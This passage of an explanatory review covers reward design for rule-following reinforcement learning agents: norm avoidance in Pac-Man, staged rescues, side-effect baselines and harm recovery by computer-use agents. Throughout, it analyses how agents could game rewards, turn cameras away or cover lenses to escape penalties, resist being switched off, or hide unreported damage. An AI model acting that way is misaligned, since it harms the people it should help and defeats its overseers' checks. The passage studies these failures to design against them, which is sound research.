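Strict ranking can also produce useless behaviour. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk, so the car never leaves the garage. In their 2026 work, they therefore let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one. They also stopped calculating penalties and instead searched for them by trying 100 combinations for each set of norms.

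This made it possible to use neural networks in the game Pac-Man, where the player eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can also eat ghosts for 200 points each. Without any norms, agents trained with PPO ate about 3.6 ghosts per game. With a penalty for eating ghosts, they ate about 0.005 per game and still won 89% of games, compared with 85% without the penalty. Their average score fell from 1,498 to 839, mostly because they gave up the points for ghosts.

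A harder test combined the ban with two other norms. Pac-Man had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, which conflicts with the ban, and had to stand still for one turn after eating any ghost, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The PPO agents missed the deadline in only 3% of games and almost always stood still after eating a ghost. They ate about 1.10 ghosts per game, barely more than the 1.03 they ate without the duty to stand still. A bonus for standing still could have encouraged them to eat more ghosts, but the penalty gave no such incentive.

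Results were much worse with DQN, another common training method. When the only norms were the ban and the deadline, DQN agents missed the deadline in 41% of games and won 18%. Agents that learned from images of the screen also failed to handle conflicting norms. Neufeld and colleagues think this is because the penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the decisions that led to it. They also warn that a system that misidentifies events may punish innocent acts or miss violations.

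### Staying out of reach of a duty

Every route to the market on the merchant's map passes through a dangerous area. When Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant only the norm against entering such areas, it complied but did no work, circling near its home until time ran out.

With duties to help, this kind of avoidance can leave people without help. Suppose the agent in the Safe/Danger example loses 10 for every step on which it ignores a person it has noticed in danger, and receives no bonus for rescues. It will rescue that person, because a rescue lowers its reward by only 1. But it would do better never to notice anyone in danger:

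| What the agent does while the person is safe | Bonus of 10 for a rescue | Penalty of 10 for ignoring someone |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, with a 5% chance of noticing an accident | 8.2 | −0.9 |
| Patrols, with a 20% chance | 20.3 | −11.6 |
| Turns its camera away for good | 0 | 0 |

The bonus makes the agent look for people to help, while the penalty makes it turn its camera away. Under the penalty, turning the camera away would be worthwhile if it lowered the agent's reward by less than 0.9.

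A restraining bolt can reduce the problem because it has its own sensors. If they detect a swimmer in trouble, the bolt can penalise the agent even when the agent's camera points elsewhere. But if the duty applies only to agents near the pool, the agent can still avoid it by staying away.

### Bringing about an exception

An agent can also escape a penalty by making an exception apply. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this *norm avoidance*, meaning that the agent follows the formal rule but gets around its purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) compares it to adopting a dog during a Covid lockdown to be allowed outside.

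In his main example, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost beside it to protect itself. Eating ghosts still earns extra points, so Pac-Man gains by walking up to orange ghosts and eating them in "self-defence". This resembles manufactured harm, except that Pac-Man creates the conditions for escaping a penalty rather than for earning a bonus.

To detect norm avoidance, Alcaraz asks whether the agent is responsible for *defeating* the norm, which means making an exception to it apply. The agent learns a value Q_D(s, a, n) for each norm n, which is 0 if action a in state s will not lead to an exception and −1 if it certainly will. It is responsible if it takes action a when some other action x was available with

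Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

Suppose Pac-Man has an 80% chance of ending up beside an orange ghost if it moves left and a 10% chance if it moves right. The moves have values of −0.8 and −0.1, so Pac-Man is responsible if it moves left. If every move led to an orange ghost with the same probability, it would not be responsible. The agent keeps a record of its responsibility for the rest of the run. A designer could use the same test to withhold a rescue bonus from an agent that caused the danger.

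The test has no minimum difference between the two chances, so Pac-Man would also count as responsible if they were 10% and 9%. With differences that small, errors in the learned values could decide the result.

Alcaraz proposes three ways to use this information. All of them rank objectives, so that no amount of task reward can make up for a violation:

- **Lex** first minimises violations, then forbidden acts under exceptions that the agent brought about itself, and then maximises task reward.
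- **Lex-C** also tries to reach the agent's goals, and prefers routes to them that follow the norm even when an exception applies.
- **Lex-O** works like Lex-C but excuses an agent that brought about the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal.

He tested them on six small cases. In the car cases, a car may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. In the energy cases, an agent may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its best amount from a shared pool. In the tram cases, a tram may break the speed limit only if it is late.

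| Case | Intended behaviour | Task reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, no detour | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked road, with a detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent can use less energy just to qualify | Use the normal amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent can use less by sharing with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
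| Tram can wait for extra passengers, then speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tram at a busy stop can make up time later | Wait, then shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the six cases, the agent that maximised only task reward behaved as intended in one, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. But three of the first agent's five failures were plain violations, such as speeding when the tram was not late. An agent with ordinary penalties might have avoided those, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new methods improve on a normative restraining bolt. Alcaraz also chose the cases and the intended behaviour, and he accepts that someone who disagrees about the sharing case might prefer Lex-C.

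The outcomes of actions were certain in all six cases. If they were uncertain, a strict ranking could again result in the car that never leaves the garage, so Alcaraz suggests allowing some tolerance at each step. His methods also don't cover agents that work together. Two agents could each create the exception that the other needs, and neither would be responsible for defeating its own norm.

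## Which other reward designs pay for repair without paying for harm?

A penalty for neglecting a duty gives an agent a reason to stay where the duty doesn't apply. A *state cost*, the penalty for each step that someone spends in a harmful state, avoids this because it applies whatever the agent is doing. A designer who prefers to keep a bonus for rescues can limit how many times the agent receives it, or withhold it when the agent caused the danger.

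### Charging for every step in danger

Suppose the designer of the Safe/Danger example gives no bonus for a rescue but deducts 1 for each step that begins with the person in Danger. A rescue still lowers the agent's reward by 1, endangering the person still lowers it by 2, and the discount factor is still 0.95.

| Starting state | What the agent does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Rescues at once | −2 |
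| Danger | Delays one step, then rescues | −2.9 |
| Danger | Leaves the person there forever | −20 |
| Safe | Waits forever | 0 |
| Safe | Endangers and rescues the person once | −3.9 |
| Safe | Endangers and rescues the person forever | −40 |

The best policy is to wait in Safe and rescue in Danger. A rescue earns nothing, but it stops the deductions.

Any state cost above about 0.05 per step makes this rescue worthwhile, and a larger one only makes the cycle less attractive. Only a narrow range of rescue bonuses was safe, and none was safe when the agent lost no reward for the act of endangering someone. With the state cost, the agent would still lose 1.9 per lap in that case. The undiscounted change in potential also worked because it contains a small state cost.

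A state penalty also encourages prevention. If accidents happen on 5% of waiting steps, waiting and rescuing is worth about −1.8, while guarding the person to prevent accidents is worth 0. With the rescue bonus, the agent earned more reward by letting accidents happen.

The drawback is that the agent would lose reward whenever someone took a risk, so it might stop people from doing things they have chosen to do, for example by locking the pool. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* tested for this kind of interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. One agent earned extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, including tasks that needed the dish, so it took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. The researchers prevented this by ignoring any loss that would have happened without the agent. The paper treats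 that outcome as correct, but the same filter would make an agent indifferent to a swimmer who got into trouble without its involvement.

### Hiding the danger

A program can penalize only the danger it detects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. In the Safe/Danger example with 5% accidents, an agent would gain by covering the camera in advance if doing so lowered its reward by less than about 1.8. If the designer raised the penalty from 1 to 10 per step, the agent would gain as long as covering the camera lowered its reward by less than about 10. A large penalty for the danger state therefore doesn't encourage staged rescues, but it increases the incentive to hide people in danger.

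*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem with a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for each diamond its camera shows in a goal area. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its lens and walk to the goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has some reason to keep the lens clear if it also needs the camera to find its way. That reason disappears if the reward comes from a separate sensor. A separate sensor, such as a restraining bolt's, stops an agent from escaping a penalty by looking away, but it also gives the agent less reason to leave the sensor uncovered.

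One solution is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of the camera image. An agent that saw a swimmer go under and then covered the lens would still believe the swimmer was in danger, and would still lose reward. As Everitt and colleagues note, this works only if the reward program interprets those beliefs correctly. An agent trained to predict what it will see also has little reason to keep track of something it will never see again. A cruder safeguard is to deduct the full penalty whenever the camera is blocked, and to treat anyone who disappears from view as still in danger.

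The agent can also stop the deductions by removing the person from the count. It might carry an injured person out of the monitored area, or let them die if the program counts only the living. If a difficult rescue lowers the agent's reward by 5, rescuing at once is worth −6, while leaving someone who will die after six steps is worth about −5.3. The agent would rescue people who could survive for a long time and abandon those who needed help most urgently. To prevent this, the designer could continue the deductions after a death, or deduct 20 at once if the death ends the run. Either way, letting someone die would lower the agent's reward as much as leaving them in danger forever.

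### Paying only once

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests capping rewards, and adds that a designer may have to cap the total instead of the reward per step. Capping the total rescue bonus requires a record of past rescues, because if the state records only "Danger", the program cannot distinguish the first rescue from the hundredth.

A *reward machine* supplies the memory. Like the automaton in a restraining bolt, it has a current state that determines the reward for each event. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an agent that fetches coffee for an office. The machine moves to a second state when the agent picks up the coffee, and reaching the office gives a reward of 1 only in that state. Stepping on a decoration ends the run without a reward. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds such machines from task descriptions in everyday language.

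A machine for a one-time rescue bonus needs two states, "unpaid" and "paid". With a bonus of 10, the agent can still endanger the person and collect the payment once, which is worth

−2 + 0.95 × 9 = 6.55

Other limits give different results, but none makes a staged rescue unprofitable:

| Limit on payments | Value of staging rescues | How often the agent endangers someone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6.55 | Once |
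| Five | 27 | Five times |
| One every 20 steps | 10 | Every 20 steps |
| No limit | 67 | Every second step |

These figures leave out accidents. If accidents happen on 5% of waiting steps and the agent can earn the bonus only once, an agent that waits for a real emergency can expect about 4.4, so it still does better by causing one. This limit does raise the highest safe bonus from about 3.3 to 5.3, because an agent that stages a rescue can no longer earn the bonus honestly later.

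Limits on the bonus also leave people without help. After the last bonus, a rescue only lowers the agent's reward, so the agent ignores everyone else. If the agent can earn only one bonus every 20 steps, someone who gets into trouble too soon after the last one has to wait until another is available. A designer might instead give one bonus for each person, but the agent could then increase its reward by endangering everyone within reach once.

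Toro Icarte and colleagues also show that a reward machine cannot keep an unlimited count, because it has a finite number of states. It can count to five, but in an endless run it cannot check every rescue against a running total of the emergencies the agent has caused. It can record who caused the current emergency if something detects the cause.

### Paying only for emergencies the agent did not cause

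A reward machine could have separate states for danger caused by an accident and danger caused by the agent, and give a reward of 10 only for rescuing someone from the first. If the machine always identified the cause correctly, an agent that endangered someone and then rescued them would lose 2.95.

Imperfect detection can be enough: with a bonus of 10 and accidents on 5% of waiting steps, staging a rescue is no longer worthwhile for the agent once the machine detects about 61% of the emergencies the agent causes. That detection rate might be realistic for pushing swimmers into a pool, but much less so for leaving a gate open. The responsibility test for norms could help, because it accounts for an action's likely consequences.

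If a designer could perfectly detect which harms an agent caused, withholding the bonus for repairing them would remove the incentive to cause harm, but also the incentive to repair it. An agent that knocks someone over by mistake would earn nothing for helping them up, and helping would lower its reward by 1, so it would leave them on the ground. Adding a penalty for states in which someone is on the ground would give the agent a reason to help.

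### Comparing with what would have happened

A designer can also pay the agent for improving on what would have happened if it had acted differently. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) explains why outcome statistics alone are not enough to measure this. In its example, half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment, but only Treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it.

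| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who survive but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

A trial that recorded only survival would find no difference. A bonus for each life saved would favour treatment 2, which saves more people because it also kills some. Richens and colleagues therefore use

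V = U − λh

where U measures how well the patient does, h is how much better the patient would have done under a default action, and λ is the extra weight on harm. At λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

To calculate h, the designer needs a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes and a chance factor. The program keeps the chance factors as they were, replaces the agent's action with the default and works out the new result. For a swimmer, the wind and the cramp stay the same and only the agent's action changes. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* says it is unclear how to do it in the real world.

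A reward for improvement, unlike a rescue bonus, can encourage prevention. Suppose the agent earns 10 whenever the person is safe but would have been in danger if the agent had done nothing on that step. Guarding the person then earns an average of 0.5 per step, because it prevents an accident on 5% of steps. Guarding forever is worth 10, compared with about 8 for waiting and rescuing.

But with this reward alone, the agent would still gain from the cycle. Once the agent has pushed someone into the water, doing nothing would leave them there, so pulling them out counts as an improvement and earns 10. The designer can prevent this by also deducting 10 for the push, which makes one cycle worth −3.45. Alternatively, the designer can compare the result with a world in which the agent never acted. The person would have been safe in that world, so the agent earns nothing for the rescue.

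### The vase on the conveyor belt

The choice between these comparisons made a large difference in the experiment where an agent saved a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors at DeepMind report the experiment in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The agent earned a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and could then do anything for the rest of the 20-step run. With no penalty for side effects, it almost always left the vase safely on the floor.

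The researchers then added penalties for changing the world and varied the baseline they measured changes against. They also tested each baseline in the sushi restaurant.

| The penalty compares the world with | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| The way it was at the start | Agent saves it | Agent takes it from the customer under two of three types of penalty |
| The way it would be if the agent had never acted | Agent puts it back on the belt under most penalties | Agent leaves it alone |
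| The way it would be if the agent had skipped its last action | Agent saves it | Agent leaves it alone |

An intact vase counted as a change from a world where the agent had never acted, so the agent kept losing reward until it put the vase back on the belt. Five of the eight versions of the penalty had this effect, and a sixth sometimes did. The other two did not penalise changes the agent could reverse, so the agent lost no reward for taking the vase off the belt.

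The same problem could arise after a rescue. If someone would have drowned without the agent, they are dead in the world used for comparison. If the agent later pushed them back into the water, the program would calculate that they were no worse off.

The *stepwise* baseline solved the problem with the vase by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent was penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, at the same moment it received the reward. After that, doing nothing left the vase on the floor, so the agent had no reason to put it back.

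### An open door

Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, also led by Krakovna, described a case where the stepwise baseline fails. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. A penalty that accounts for future effects can apply to the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, but it is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so leaving the door open adds no penalty.

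The stepwise baseline has the same flaw as withholding the bonus for emergencies the agent caused. It removes the agent's reason to undo a good deed, but also its reason to keep its own mistake from getting worse.

The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to a baseline in which the agent never acted, and relying on the task reward to protect the vase. The agent could earn 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of 50 for moving it. It would lose all later rewards if it put the vase back. This design is close to a state cost because the reward depends on the vase's condition, not on the act of saving it.

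Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to protect the vase might also outweigh other damage. Some tasks have no final state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. A penalty for danger would avoid this shutdown problem, but an agent might then gain by being switched off while someone needed help. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline that distinguishes useful undoing from harmful undoing.

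Nobody seems to have since found a design that rewards repair without also rewarding harm. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests that a compromise may be desirable, in which the agent has some incentive to undo its recent actions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for side effects in an agent meant to be altruistic.

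### What counts as doing nothing

With a stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty. This is reasonable for a robot that might break vases, but ignoring a drowning person doesn't count as harm either. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments for side effects, warns that such a baseline may encourage agents to do nothing "precisely when safety demands that they act".

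The designer can choose a different default. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a negligent doctor's actions with standard medical practice. If the default for a lifeguard robot is to rescue people, ignoring someone counts as harm and rescuing them is only what the robot should have done. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a default level of well-being, which the designer also has to choose. The designer can use a causal model to work out the consequences of a default, but still has to decide how much help the agent owes people.

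In some jobs, doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which would probably crash if its driver stopped acting. A payment for improvement over doing nothing would reward the driver at every moment for not crashing. A penalty measured against doing nothing can instead miss harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes a driver on a winding road who would lose nothing for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

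Agents can also cause harm through others. In the Alignment Forum post *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent can get around penalties that use a stepwise baseline by building a second agent to act for it. Similarly, a rescuer might persuade a stranger to remove a safety barrier. A causal model could trace a resulting accident back to that conversation, but only if its designer had included conversations as a possible cause of accidents.

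### Agents that clean up after themselves

These questions now matter for language models that operate computers, because such models can both cause damage and undo it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what such an agent should do after something has gone wrong. In one of its 50 test scenarios, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of employees' private information in a company-wide channel. A good recovery is to delete the message, check who still has access, post the file in the right channel and tell the people affected.

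Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons in which people judged two recovery plans for the same incident, and used them to train a small model to score plans. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 considered ten plans and carried out the one with the highest score. People preferred its recoveries to those of the same agent without the scoring model an estimated 67% of the time. However, two people judging the same pair of plans agreed on which was better only slightly more often than chance would predict.

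The score covers only what happens after the harm, and Li and colleagues use it to choose between plans, not to train the agent. It therefore gives the agent no reason to leak the spreadsheet. That could change if a developer added the score to the reward for whole tasks. An agent that leaked the file, cleaned up and reposted it would then earn the task reward plus a recovery score, while one that posted it correctly the first time would earn only the task reward.

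Whether the agent gained from the leak would depend partly on an arbitrary constant in the scores. A model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one plan is than another, so adding 10 to every score would fit the same data. This wouldn't affect the agent's choice between plans for the same incident, but over a whole task it would add 10 to the agent's total for every recovery. A developer could avoid this by shifting the scores so that even a perfect recovery earned no more than 0, the score for having nothing to recover from. A developer could also start each training run after the damage, as the test scenarios do, so that the agent never earns a recovery score for damage it has just caused.

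Li and colleagues suggest training agents to backtrack as future work. They acknowledge that good recovery tools could weaken the incentive to invest in prevention, and say recovery should add to prevention, not replace it.

### When undoing is cheap

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) develop this concern for systems in which several agents act on a person's behalf. They support automatic *rollback*, in which the system pairs each action with another that undoes it, such as cancelling a pending payment. But they argue that easy rollback creates a *moral hazard*, where people take more risks because someone else bears the consequences. Developers want agents to interrupt users less often, so if the system quietly reverses most mistakes, they may let agents guess what a user wants instead of asking.

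An agent can gain by causing harm and then repairing it even when repairs earn no bonus. Suppose the designer uses the state cost of 1 per step, and skipping a check with the user saves the agent 3 units of reward but puts somebody in Danger. If the repair lowers the agent's reward by 1, skipping the check and repairing the damage is worth 3 − 0.95 × (1 + 1) = 1.1. If rollback removes that loss, it is worth 3 − 0.95 × 1 = 2.05. Making repairs easier helps the person in danger, but it also increases the agent's gain from putting someone in danger.

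Bhatia and Neuman propose that every rollback should permanently lower the reputation of the agent that caused the failure, even if the system reversed all the damage. In the example, losing 0.2 per step from then on would take away about 3.6, which is more than the profit. The penalty has to keep growing with each new failure, because it can't deter an agent whose reputation can't fall any further.

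They present the moral hazard as a hypothesis they have not measured, and note that researchers still dispute whether safety improvements such as seat belts make people take more risks. They compare their permanent record to aviation's records of near misses. But aviation schemes often protect people who report their own mistakes, since people would otherwise hide them. A penalty for each rollback could similarly lead agents to protect their reputation by leaving damage in place and not reporting it. To avoid this, the designer would have to penalize unrepaired damage more than a rollback, and find the damage even when the agent doesn't report it.
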